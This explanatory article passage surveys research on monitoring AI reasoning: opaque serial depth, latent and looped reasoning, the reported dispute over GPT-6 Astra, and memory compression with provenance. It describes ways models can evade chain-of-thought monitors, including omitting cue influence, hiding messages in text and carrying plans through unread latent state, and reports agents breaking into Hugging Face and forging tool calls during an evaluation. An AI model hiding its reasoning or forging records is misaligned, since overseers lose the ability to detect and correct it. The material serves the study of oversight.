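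The figure for recurrent networks is a worst case. Mamba, the recurrent model that copied text poorly, normally passes a state from token to token, but a parallel computation can produce the same outputs with only a logarithmic overhead. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. So a model can have a state too small to hold a long text and still do little hidden serial reasoning.

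### What counts as readable

All these numbers depend on which nodes someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't formally define "readable," but they suggest two ways to judge it. An inspector can test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone, or look at how the model learned to produce the node's content. If the model learned by imitating human writing, the words should mean roughly what they mean to people, though later training for other goals weakens that argument.

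Sheffield and colleagues, who did this work at Redwood Research, turn the argument from training into a rule that a company can apply before it trains anything. They call a node *natural-language-rooted* if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce the node's outputs by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code and images as well as prose, and also the outputs of other models' rooted nodes.
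- Nobody has widened the range of possible outputs. Coconut's vectors fail this condition, and so do new tokens that a model invents for its own reasoning.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. This closes a loophole, since a company could otherwise translate vectors into text with a natural language autoencoder, translate them straight back, and call the text in between readable.

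They also conclude from these conditions that training must not pass error signals backwards through the node (backpropagation), because that would adjust the node's content to suit the next layer without tying it to any human meaning.

The two groups disagree about Soft Thinking, which feeds weighted mixtures of word embeddings back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the mixtures as readable because they are made of ordinary tokens and the training is unchanged, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's original training did not include such mixtures. Over 1,000 reasoning steps, this judgement changes the calculated depth by a factor of 1,000.

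The Redwood rule is also lenient about legibility, since a model's tokens still count as rooted if ordinary training gradually turns its written reasoning into jargon that nobody can follow. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that a company can use when it decides what to build, before there is any reasoning to inspect. They considered requiring legible text, but worried that companies would then train the text to look clean, which could make it a less faithful record of the model's reasoning. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, though people may not be able to understand them.

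### A worked case

For a standard transformer in which every layer can attend to the whole text, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx (17 + 4a + b)\,L$$

Here $L$ is again the number of layers, $a$ is the base-2 logarithm of the width and $b$ that of the text's length in tokens, both rounded up. Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens. The logarithms are 13 and 17, so

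$$(17 + 4 \times 13 + 17) \times 60 = 86 \times 60 = 5{,}160$$

This figure isn't comparable with the Gemma bounds above, because Redwood's gates are more powerful. Each gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to $10^{26}$ of them. Redwood Research puts Gemma 3 1B at 1,954 under these rules, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. The approximation gives 1,976 for the same model, so it seems accurate enough for rough work. Because the choice of gates affects the result this much, Redwood Research recommends reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both calculated the same way.

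If the 60-layer model reasons in text, its depth stays at 5,160 however long it reasons, because the count starts again at every token. If it takes 1,000 latent steps in a row, the depth becomes

$$1{,}000 \times 5{,}160 = 5{,}160{,}000$$

Now suppose that after every 50 latent steps the system makes the model write a note, discards the vectors and continues from the text alone. The longest opaque path then covers 50 steps:

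$$50 \times 5{,}160 = 258{,}000$$

The notes cut the depth by a factor of 20, but it is still 50 times the depth of the model that writes at every step. It is also about 15 times the highest depth Redwood Research found for any open model that reasons in text, which was below 17,000.

### Readouts and caches that leave the path open

The reduction to 258,000 depends on discarding the vectors. Suppose instead that at each step $i$ the model computes a readable comment $w_i$ from its state $s_i$, and then computes its next state from both:

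$$w_i = G(s_i), \qquad s_{i+1} = F(s_i, w_i)$$

An inspector can now read 1,000 comments. But the path $s_1 \to s_2 \to \dots \to s_{1000}$ bypasses all of them, so the depth is still about 5.2 million, even though the model reads its own comments. The comment at step 400 might be "comparing return flights" while $s_{400}$ also carries the allergy, or a plan to ignore it, to $s_{401}$.

A leftover cache has the same effect. If the model writes a note at step 50 but keeps the keys and values from its latent steps, step 51 can read them directly and continue from where step 50 stopped. To get the benefit of the note, the system has to delete the latent entries and rebuild the cache from text.

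An ordinary transformer also keeps its cache from token to token, but this doesn't increase its depth. Each layer reads only cache entries computed at that same layer, so however many tokens information passes through, it can go through no more layers than it would on a single token.

Looped models can break this rule. In the LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, MBaert (2026) points to a memory-saving option described in the paper on the looped model Huginn. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but has cache space for only five. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored. Loop 1 of the next token reads what loop 6 computed for the previous token, so it starts about five loops ahead. After 1,000 tokens, the longest path contains about 5,000 loops, although no token received more than ten. The model still has to write 1,000 tokens to get that far,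 but they could be filler. Sheffield and colleagues accept the point and note that depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a public issue on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with recurrent depth. According to Hashim, the report's source was an unnamed person "with knowledge of Astra's development". Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Redwood's depth measure, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

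OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), another LessWrong post, reports that Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni soon made similar statements. Their names come first on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, the paper that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. The post adds that, according to The Information, OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

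Pachocki's reasoning is sound, though limited. A model that runs 32 layers twice has about the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once, and nobody objected when companies added layers in the usual way. Astral Codex Ten argues that looping may even be weaker than adding layers, because a repeated layer reuses its weights and brings no new knowledge. Limited computing budgets are also a reason to expect few loops, because each loop takes computing time and a model that loops more per token can write fewer tokens on the same budget.

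Some critics replied, Hashim reports, that any step that weakens monitoring, whatever its size, breaches a norm the industry should keep. Others worry that OpenAI could have trained Astra to use many loops but be running it with few for now, and that competition could push the number up later. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* offers a guess that Astra uses three or four loops, and notes that Huginn, which averaged 32 loops in training, could use 64 afterwards. But the post also includes an AI-written literature summary, according to which larger experiments since Huginn have used far fewer loops, with four in a model called Ouro and two in Loopie, the largest looped model so far. It isn't clear that many loops would be worthwhile at the scale of a commercial model.

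Sheffield and colleagues question the choice of GPT-4 for comparison. OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor. That would be a large jump by past standards. Redwood Research estimates that the depth of frontier models would double only every three to four years if current trends in open models and computing power continued. GPT-4's depth is also secret, so outsiders can't work out what depth "a factor of two" implies.

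MBaert goes further, objecting that Pachocki did not disclose how Astra's cache works or whether his figure covers one token or a whole answer. There is no public evidence that Astra uses the shared cache described above, but if it did, its depth per token could be modest while its depth over a long answer had no fixed limit.

MBaert also tested what Astra can do without writing out intermediate steps. The test gave models long lists of small calculations, each using earlier results, and asked for only the final value. At a 50% success rate, Astra handled lists about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could handle, and seven times as long as those GPT-4 could. MBaert then found that Astra could guess some answers using statistical shortcuts, and wrote new versions of the test to block the most obvious shortcuts. On those versions, Astra's lead over the other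 models shrank to roughly a factor of three.

This is one person's informal test, and it can't separate extra depth from better training. The first version suggests that training matters a good deal, because GPT-5.6 Sol did almost twice as well as GPT-4, though it may be no deeper. But the result is evidence against treating Pachocki's figure as a measure of how much Astra can work out without writing down intermediate steps, because a model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth managed chains several times as long.

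OpenAI's system card for Astra, published on 3 September, reports substantially lower monitorability than for earlier models, according to Sheffield and colleagues. They say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. A change in training could also have lowered monitorability, and Redwood's measure would not detect that. The next day, *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) said that the model does more of its thinking beyond human oversight. That may be right, but the evidence for looping is still only one unnamed source and a reply that did not deny it. Both the September version of Redwood's paper and the later one leave the cause of the drop open.

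### Incomplete or unfaithful reasoning

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text may leave out what decided the answer or give a different reason. Suppose the traveller's company has added a line praising one airline to the assistant's instructions. Because of that line, the assistant books the airline, but it writes "best connection for these dates". A monitor who reads the reasoning will miss the line's influence.

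Researchers test for this by planting a cue in a prompt and checking whether a model that follows the cue mentions doing so. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) compares several models this way. Gemini 3 Flash followed cues most often, but its rate of failing to mention them was about average. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of failing to mention them, though it followed cues only moderately often. So a developer can't use how often a model follows cues to estimate how often it will fail to mention them.

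Defenders of written reasoning reply that their claim is about hard tasks, which they argue require writing. Following a cue takes very little computation, and the assistant can favour an airline within a single pass, so it doesn't have to mention the reason. The defenders predict that concealment becomes difficult when the model can't do the hidden part of the task without writing.

Some evidence supports that prediction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe studies from 2025 that used tasks models do well only when they write out their reasoning. In these studies, researchers looked for prompts that would let a model do the task while hiding what it was doing from a monitor, but the models struggled to do both. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* adds that whether a model needs to write depends on the model and the task, and that models don't always conceal a cue even when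 they could. A task that required writing last year may now fit in one pass, so developers have to check again for each new model.

Even if a model has to pass information through its tokens, it could in principle use a code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers are capable of hiding messages in text undetectably, and expect that enough deliberate training would produce this. One could check for this by replacing the written reasoning with a paraphrase that keeps its ordinary meaning. If the model then does worse, it may have been relying on something other than that meaning. But this test can give false alarms. Redwood Research cites work in which paraphrasing moderately reduced performance, partly because it removed words that expressed doubt.

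Readable tokens also show intermediate results, but not necessarily how the model reached them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that revises a whole draft at each step. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader knows that the answer changed but not why. Chains of thought usually show more of the reasoning, because models learned from people who explained their steps.

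The most worrying gap may be that harmful acts don't always need long reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and some of them forged tool calls, the records of what an agent asked other software to do. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* revises its author's earlier view that a model would need an elaborate unwritten plan to get past its overseers. It concludes from the incident that a model might only need to think of forging tool calls, and could then do the rest of its planning where it isn't monitored. If that is right, a low depth still makes hidden plans harder, but by less than the trip-planning example suggests.

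### Reporting depth to outsiders

Much of the Astra dispute arose because outsiders had only one sentence of information from the company. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish opaque serial depth regularly and to let third parties verify it. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. They would give the rough spread of depths across these models, how the depths were calculated, and ideally the largest depth in real use. The companies would also apply the same method to models whose design is public, to give readers a basis for comparison.

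Redwood Research suggests that verifiers could interview employees instead of seeing the designs, and that employees would have a way to tell verifiers about false statements. This protects trade secrets, but the result would depend on what employees know and are willing to say.

The proposal also asks companies to share what they know about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, perhaps every six months, and to give outside experts the unredacted results. Depth doesn't capture the effects of ordinary training, so this evidence might let outsiders tell whether Astra became harder to monitor because of its loops or for some other reason. Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that such a design can be safely monitored, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research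 concedes that all this would reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest matters more.

A published depth could still overstate or understate how much hidden reasoning a system can do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, gets 12,200 of its depth from a normalisation routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so hidden reasoning is very unlikely to happen there. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its own definition. Agents that exchange vectors could also do far more hidden work together than one agent alone, with little increase in depth if they work in parallel. Under the proposal, companies would therefore disclose separately whether their agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of one another's caches.

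## The case for keeping the original record and returning to it

A note in plain words is still a compression. The booking assistant might shorten the traveller's request to "Lisbon, 14 May, under 900 euros, dietary needs", and an inspector who read it would not learn about the peanuts. People who favour keeping the source think a summary or a vector may omit almost anything, as long as the original still exists and the system can go back to it.

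Text takes up little disk space, so a system can archive the whole transcript while the model works from something much shorter. With the full archive, nobody has to guess in advance which details will matter. If a user mentions an allergy, for example, the record of it is still there when they later need it for an airline's form.

### The procedure

For the booking assistant, going back to the source would work like this:

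1. Store the source. The system saves each message and tool result unaltered, with its date and sender.
2. Attach a pointer. When the system compresses messages 1 to 4 into a summary or a vector, it records that the result came from messages 1 to 4.
3. Decide when to return. The airline's form asks about medical needs, for instance, and the summary has nothing specific.
4. Read the source. The system follows the pointer and loads the original messages.
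5. Settle any conflict. If the summary has a budget of 900 euros and a later message has 1,100, the system needs a rule, such as using the traveller's latest instruction.
6. Recompute whatever depended on the old value. With a budget of 1,100 euros, the list of affordable flights is out of date.

The last step is possible only if the system kept the inputs to its earlier conclusions. Say the assistant has added up the extras for the trip: 100 euros for luggage, 90 for a transfer and 50 for a seat. It stores the total, 240, but not the parts. Then the transfer company corrects its price from 90 to 70. If the assistant had kept the parts, it could compute the new total as 100 + 70 + 50 = 220.

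With only the total, the assistant can't tell which prices it added. The 240 could be 100 + 90 + 50, or it could be 120 + 70 + 50, which already includes the right price. There are 28,441 ways to divide 240 among three items in whole euros. Subtracting the 20 euros gives the right answer only if the total included the transfer at 90, which the assistant can't confirm from the total alone.

### What happens when only the conclusion survives

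In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) uses the term *re-derivation basis* for a memory from which a reader can compute the answer, and recompute it after someone corrects one of the inputs. Kwon, an independent researcher, tested what language models do with and without such a basis.

In a typical problem, the opening message lists 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2 but includes a false subtotal of $27 for the pens. The model therefore answers $55 instead of $46, and later turns reuse the wrong figure. Kwon then compresses the conversation into a short note. A model in a new session gets only this note and a correction identifying the pens subtotal as the mistake, without the answer. A program checks whether the model's new total is exactly right.

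At the tightest compression, a "conclusion note" kept only the wrong total, while a "source note" with the same character budget kept the line items and left out the total. Kwon also padded some conclusion notes with neutral filler until they were at least as long as the source notes, to rule out length as the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B recovered the right total from source notes in 99% of cases, and Grok 4.3 did so in all of them. Neither model ever recovered it from conclusion notes, padded or not.

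Kwon acknowledges that these zeros follow from the definition, since nobody can rebuild a sum from a wrong total. But for these models, a lossy memory was worse than an empty one. Both declined to answer every time they were given an empty note, but when given a conclusion note, Llama returned a wrong total in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%. Grok's wrong answers were always the total in the note.

Four of the eight models that Kwon tested behaved this way. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer with either kind of note. But when Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many software tools do, these four returned the inherited wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. When the note was empty, they sometimes made up a number, but it was never the same wrong total.

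Kwon also ran the comparison on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the database after the agent has acted. Agents made the right exchange in 76% of cases with source notes and in 6% with conclusion notes. Weaker models often took wrong actions with empty notes too, so this test confirms that the source matters but not that a lossy memory is worse than none. When Kwon required an action but let agents pass the case to a human, GPT-5.4 always passed it on. Without that option, it made the wrong exchange 79% of the time.

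Errors also spread when an agent builds each memory from the previous one. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases, with a planted error in the first and a limit of 200 characters per note. When the notes recorded the conclusion (the total), Llama got an average of 7.3 of the eight totals wrong, and a correction at the end never fixed the final one. Notes that recorded the source (the items themselves) worked well for one or two purchases, but by the eighth the items no longer fit and the correction failed every time. This seems a good reason to keep the source outside the note, where the limit doesn't apply.

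Most of Kwon's problems are synthetic, with a few exact inputs and one checkable answer. A traveller's taste in hotels has no such inputs, so the results are of little use in deciding how to store it.

### Checking a memory before the source disappears

Even a system that deletes the source can check the compressed note against it first. Kwon proposes a simple text search for the source items in the note, which needs no model. If the note has a total but none of the line items, the search flags it. For the trip's extras, it would flag a note that gives only "240". The search can't show whether 240 is out of date, but the flag means that nobody could correct the figure from the note if it were.

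A stricter check recomputes the answer from the note and compares it with the answer from the full source. If the note had kept the 100 and the 90 but lost the 50, the note would give 190 and fail the check. In Kwon's tests, this check flagged all 456 notes that had lost an item. Without any warning, Claude Opus 4.8 presented the sum of the surviving items as the total in all 96 test cases.

Both checks require the program to identify which items matter. Kwon tested whether a model could do this while summarising a conversation of about 25 turns in which one dull rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined an amount of money. With an ordinary request for a summary, the share of answers that another model could later correct fell from 46% to zero as the notes got shorter. When the model was asked to keep whatever was needed to recompute the answer, the share stayed between 56% and 82%.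 So a better instruction helps a lot, but the summaries still lose many sources that an archive would have kept.

### Expanding a summary in LightThinker++

In *LightThinker++*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that can return to the original record. They started from LightThinker, which compresses each finished reasoning step into a few gist tokens and discards the text. In one school maths problem, the model needed the numbers 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but the compressed state kept only the last two. The model gave a wrong final answer, although it had already reached the right one in its reasoning.

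LightThinker++ uses text summaries instead of gist tokens and keeps each step $k$ in two forms, the full reasoning $R_k$ and a summary $Z_k$. At any time, the model's context contains one of them:

$$m_k = \begin{cases} Z_k & \text{if step } k \text{ is archived} \\ R_k & \text{if step } k \text{ is active} \end{cases}$$

The model controls this with three actions. *Commit* archives a finished step and leaves its summary in the context. *Expand* brings back the step's full text, using the step number as a pointer, and *fold* reduces it to the summary again.

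Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the model had worked out that John has 2 Lego sets, but the compressed record had not reliably kept this. When the model needed the number, it expanded the earlier step, found the fact and continued.

The experiments measured how much returning to the original record helps by comparing the full system with a version that could only commit. The same models were also trained on complete reasoning that stayed in the context. The accuracy figures below are averages over four benchmarks, and "peak" is the largest number of tokens in the context at once.

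| Version | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Peak | Llama3.1-8B accuracy | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in context | 59.62 | 3,120 | 60.48 | 3,143 |
| Summaries only | 53.60 | 811 | 53.04 | 787 |
| Summaries with expand and fold | 60.02 | 940 | 61.56 | 999 |

Using only summaries lowered scores by 6 to 7 points. Letting the model reopen them recovered the loss and added only 100 to 200 tokens to the peak. The difference was largest on GPQA, the hardest of the four benchmarks, where Qwen scored 24.75 with summaries only and 35.69 with the full system. The model also reopened summaries more often on GPQA, where expand and fold made up 21.5% of its memory actions, compared with 5.8% on the easier MMLU.

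These results show that expansion can repair the damage done by summarising, but not that the long reasoning was worth having. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen, which writes much shorter chains of thought, scored 61.21 with a peak of 675 tokens.

Long reasoning is harder to avoid in web research, where an agent reads page after page. Zhu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for web research with and without memory actions. The version with memory actions scored 44.0 against 38.3 on xBench-DeepSearch, 36.9 against 31.5 on BrowseComp-ZH and 18.1 against 16.0 on BrowseComp-EN. Its context stayed between 30,000 and 40,000 tokens, while the other version's grew to about 100,000.

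Here the summaries helped even when the agent couldn't return to the original text, probably because web pages contain so much irrelevant text. Committing alone raised the first two scores to 41.7 and 34.8, so expand and fold added a little over 2 points to each. The two agents also learned from different sets of examples, so the memory actions may not account for the whole gain.

### Vectors with a record behind them

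LightThinker++ keeps everything in text, but a system can also work from vectors and keep the source they were made from. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate websites by looking at the screen. It stores the screenshots and actions from earlier tasks, along with the older steps of the current one. For each decision, it retrieves the three most similar earlier tasks and turns each into a block of eight vectors. It also turns every four older steps of the current task into a block of the same size.

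The system recomputes these vectors at every step, and they depend on what the agent is doing. One stored shopping trip can therefore yield different vectors when the agent is searching than when it is checking a product page. An inspector can't read the vectors but can find out which stored record they came from.

Across five benchmarks, the agent completed an average of 48.3% of tasks. A version with fixed blocks, trained only to predict the next action, averaged 33.7%, and an agent with no memory averaged 28.5%. The agent completed only 33.2% when given the complete retrieved records, so rereading everything isn't necessarily the best way to use a source. But Zhang and colleagues trained the component that produces the vectors on more than 23,000 examples, while the agent had no special training in reading the complete records.

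A smaller test supports the same conclusion. For each of 100 decisions, annotators marked the most relevant fragment of a stored record. Fixed and freshly computed vectors worked about equally well when built from this fragment alone. When the system compressed the complete record, accuracy fell by 22 to 25 points with fixed vectors and by 6 to 12 points with fresh ones. With the record still available, the system could pick out what the current step needed.

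### Missing provenance

Few agent memories seem to come with records good enough for the whole procedure. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next. The properties it looks for in each stored item include *provenance* (the source, time and processing that produced it) and *recoverability* (whether anyone can undo what followed from it). The survey found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it, and it calls rollback the rarest capability. Its pilot test also identifies governance fields that current memory software doesn't expose.

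If the assistant has no record of where the 900-euro budget came from, it has no basis for choosing between that figure and a newer one that conflicts with it. It also cannot find the other conclusions that relied on the 900-euro figure.

Keeping the original also makes it harder to delete information. If the traveller asks the company to delete her medical details, deleting her message isn't enough, because summaries and vectors made from it may survive. Ding and colleagues list deletion requests that have reached only part of a system as one of the problems of persistent state. Pointers would help the company find the derived copies, but once the message is gone, nobody can check any copies the company missed.

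A complete archive doesn't help if the system can't find the right passage in it. In one of Kwon's experiments, a system stored every turn of the conversation and retrieved the four that best matched the correction. Claude Sonnet and Opus then recovered the right total in only 7% of cases. In a smaller test with Llama, searching for the original line items instead made no clear difference. The line items had appeared once in the conversation, followed by many repetitions of the wrong total, so the search mostly found the repetitions. A pointer from the total to the message with the line items would have made the search unnecessary.

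In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated facts that a memory system never stored from facts that it stored but its search couldn't find. They had agents help 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, and then tried to reconstruct those characteristics from what five memory systems had kept. Recovery scores were around 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they used the whole store, and lower still when they used only the five items that the system's own search returned. The systems had captured much of the raw conversation but had seldom turned it into short statements that a search could find.

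### Knowing when to go back

The main weakness of this approach is that something has to prompt the model to return to the original record. The Lego case was favourable because the problem required a number and the model could detect that it was missing. A compulsory question about medical needs on the airline's form would expose the missing allergy in the same way, but the assistant could leave an optional comments box empty without any sign that something was wrong.

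LightThinker++ lets the model decide when to return to the original record. The model expands its compressed memory more often on hard questions, which suggests that it has learned something about when to look back. But the expansion rate doesn't measure how often it should have looked back and didn't. The training examples don't help much with this either, since Zhu and colleagues kept only those that used every memory action and ended in a correct answer, so the model never saw an example in which a forgotten fact went unnoticed and led to a wrong answer.

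Kwon tested this kind of unnoticed loss in the game Battleship by removing the models' record of their earlier shots. The strongest models then aimed 77% to 91% of their shots at squares they had already fired at. Claude Opus and Sonnet never reported that they couldn't tell where they had fired. The test used only eight boards per condition, but a model that doesn't detect that its record is missing probably won't request it.

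A fixed schedule avoids the problem because the system returns to the record whether or not the model detects a need. FocusMem returns to its records at every step. In a shopping test, this raised the time per step from 7.7 to 13.1 seconds, but the agent needed fewer steps, so the time per task rose by only about half. The booking assistant could save time by rereading the traveller's messages only before steps that are hard to undo, such as paying or submitting a form, but it might then spend an hour comparing the wrong flights before the first reread.

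A system can have fixed rules for compressing its record but no schedule for returning to the original. In *ARSM* (Man, Ye and Ma, 2026), an agent labels the outcome of each action as ongoing, a milestone, a failure or a success, and a program shortens the record accordingly. This reduced token costs by up to 82%. The rules extend, fold and prune the record, but none reopens an old tool result. That may do little harm in programming, where the agent can usually open the file again, but a remark that a traveller made three weeks ago is available only if someone stored it.

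With an external check, a person or a program makes the decision. The traveller may spot an error herself, or a program may compare the completed form with her stored request. The program doesn't rely on the model to detect its own gaps, but it will find the missing allergy only if someone has set it to check for medical needs.

It also matters whether the program can block the next step or only warn the model. Kwon added a line to incomplete notes stating how many of the original items they still contained. Claude Opus 4.8 then pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 cases, but Llama did so in only 6. The recompute check rejects an incomplete note before any model reads it, so it works equally well for both.

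None of these studies compares all three triggers on the same task, but the evidence against relying on the model alone is fairly strong. Requiring the booking assistant to reread the record before payment seems a sensible minimum. The model could still choose to expand earlier records at other times.

### After the system has read the source

Finding the right record doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. When Kwon's notes kept the line items with the planted subtotal and wrong total, Llama recovered the right answer in only 61% of cases, compared with 99% when the notes kept the items alone. Grok succeeded every time with either note. At least for weaker models, it seems better to replace a wrong conclusion with the source than to keep both.

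Always trusting the source is risky because someone could tamper with it. When Kwon inserted a fabricated source or pressed a false claim over four turns, the strongest models kept the right answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while Llama did so in at most 27%. The archive therefore needs protection from later changes, and the dates and senders stored with each message matter as much as the text.

A record can also be correct without the model having used it. The agents that Ma and colleagues tested completed nearly all their tasks even without a memory, so a successful booking is poor evidence that the assistant consulted a record. Zhang and colleagues tested for use more directly by changing the records and watching what the agent did. On the same 100 decisions, removing the records eliminated most of the benefit, and replacing them with records from other decisions on similar sites preserved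 only a little of it.

That is good evidence that the records influenced the agent on average, but it doesn't show whether they influenced any particular decision. A log may show that the assistant opened the traveller's message just before it wrote "peanut allergy" on the airline's form, but the words could have come from an old customer profile. Someone would have to change the message and run the booking again to find out.

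## The case for testing a latent state by reconstructing its source

An inspector can test a vector against the archived request it was made from. If the booking assistant's vector holds the flight, the 900-euro limit and the peanut allergy, a decoder should be able to reconstruct the request from the vector alone. If the decoder's version leaves out the allergy, the assistant can reread the original request before it fills in any forms. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?*, argue that a question should be recoverable from any latent state that represents it faithfully. If it isn't, they conclude, the state has lost information that the task needs.

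This test requires no labeled data, because the source is the correct answer and contains every detail of the request.

The result still depends on the decoder, as it did with gist tokens. For a source $s$ and a state $z$, a fairer score than raw recovery is the improvement over the same decoder without the state:

$$\log p(s \mid z) - \log p(s)$$

Kuratov and colleagues used this comparison to avoid crediting a vector with words that the decoder could guess.

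Developers use reconstruction in training to shape the vectors that a model will produce later, but this doesn't check the vector for any particular traveller. They also use it when the model answers, when a program can apply it to the current request.

### Restoring hidden parts of a reasoning trace

The largest deployment of the training method is on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, where a language model suggests products. Written reasoning for this task takes about 2,840 tokens per case, which is too slow for hundreds of millions of shoppers. In *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report*, the RecGPT Team (2026) replaced the written reasoning with at most ten latent tokens.

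For each training case, a larger model first writes out its reasoning. A program cuts this trace into segments of up to 20 lines and assigns one latent token to each segment. A trace of 130 lines gets seven tokens, and anything after line 200 gets none. The program then hides some segments behind their tokens and trains the model to restore the text, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{J}) = -\log p_\theta(R_{\mathcal{J}} \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_K, y, \mathcal{P})$$

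Here $\mathcal{J}$ lists the hidden segments and $R_{\mathcal{J}}$ is their text. Each $e_j$ is a latent token if segment $j$ is hidden and ordinary text if it isn't. The model also receives the shopper's profile and click history $x$, the final product suggestions $y$, and an instruction $\mathcal{P}$ to restore the missing text.

In the team's example, a trace about a badminton player has three segments. One describes the player's taste in rackets, the next lists equipment from recent clicks, and the last states which suggestions to keep. The model might have to restore the equipment list from its token and the other two segments, or restore all three segments from their tokens.

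The team measured how often the model's top 30 predictions included a product category the shopper went on to click. The hit rate was 0.305 with no reasoning, 0.351 with written reasoning and 0.346 with latent tokens. Reinforcement learning raised the latent-token rate to 0.369. Processing 1,000 cases took 295 seconds with latent tokens and 1,020 seconds with written reasoning.

So the latent version kept most of the benefit of written reasoning at much lower cost. The RecGPT Team also claims that the latent tokens decode into a faithful explanation, and the evidence for that is much weaker. When the model restores a trace, it can see both the shopper's history and the final suggestions. In one published example, with all eight segments hidden, the restored text says that the shopper likes cute cartoon decorations for her car. Her profile already says so, and the suggestions include a cartoon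 car ornament. The missing control is to ask for the same text without the latent tokens:

$$\log p(R \mid x, z, y) - \log p(R \mid x, y)$$

The team reports neither term. One reason to expect a small difference is that the latent tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary, which implies that the first token enters the model as the same vector for every shopper. If so, anything specific to this shopper has to come from $x$ and $y$, which the model reads again when it restores the trace. The restored text would then be a new explanation of a known suggestion, and could differ from the reasoning that produced the suggestion.

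### Tying each latent step to a written one

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, give the decoder much less help. They began with a failure in Coconut, whose accuracy fell to 12.5% when they raised the number of latent steps from four to five. The vectors had become nearly identical, and reading them through the model's output layer gave mostly numbers, with hardly any operators such as plus and minus. They attribute the failure to the training, which did not specify what each vector should hold.

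Take a problem whose written solution is 12 × 3 = 36, 9 × 2 = 18, 17 × 2 = 34, 36 + 18 + 34 = 88. In SIM-CoT, the model produces one latent state $z_k$ for each of the four steps. A separate decoder receives only $z_k$, without the problem or the other latent states, and has to write step $k$. The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for the written steps and one for the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,<t})$$

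$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid x, z_{1:K}, a_{<t})$$

Here $y_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of written step $k$, $a_t$ is a token of the answer, and $x$ is the problem. Training backpropagates the decoder's errors through $z_k$ into the main model, so the model learns to encode step $k$ in that state. The model doesn't use the decoder to answer, so the decoder adds no computation at inference, but a developer can keep it to read the latent steps.

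The scores below are percentages of school maths problems solved. CODI is the method that trains latent reasoning to match a model that writes.

| Model | Latent method | Without SIM-CoT | With SIM-CoT | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

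SIM-CoT helped in every row, but the two larger models still did much better when they wrote out their reasoning. The method in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) came closer to matching written reasoning. It runs the model's layers several times over a block of latent positions and trains the model's own output layer to turn each position into one token of the written solution. With Llama 3.2 3B, it came within one point of written reasoning. A version with a separate decoder, modelled on SIM-CoT, did about as well at that size but worse on smaller models.

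*EndoCoT* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser tie in an image generator that solves mazes and Sudoku puzzles. The method pulls only the final latent state towards the vector that the model computes from the correct written solution. No decoder reconstructs any text, so an inspector can't tell from a small distance between the two vectors which details match.

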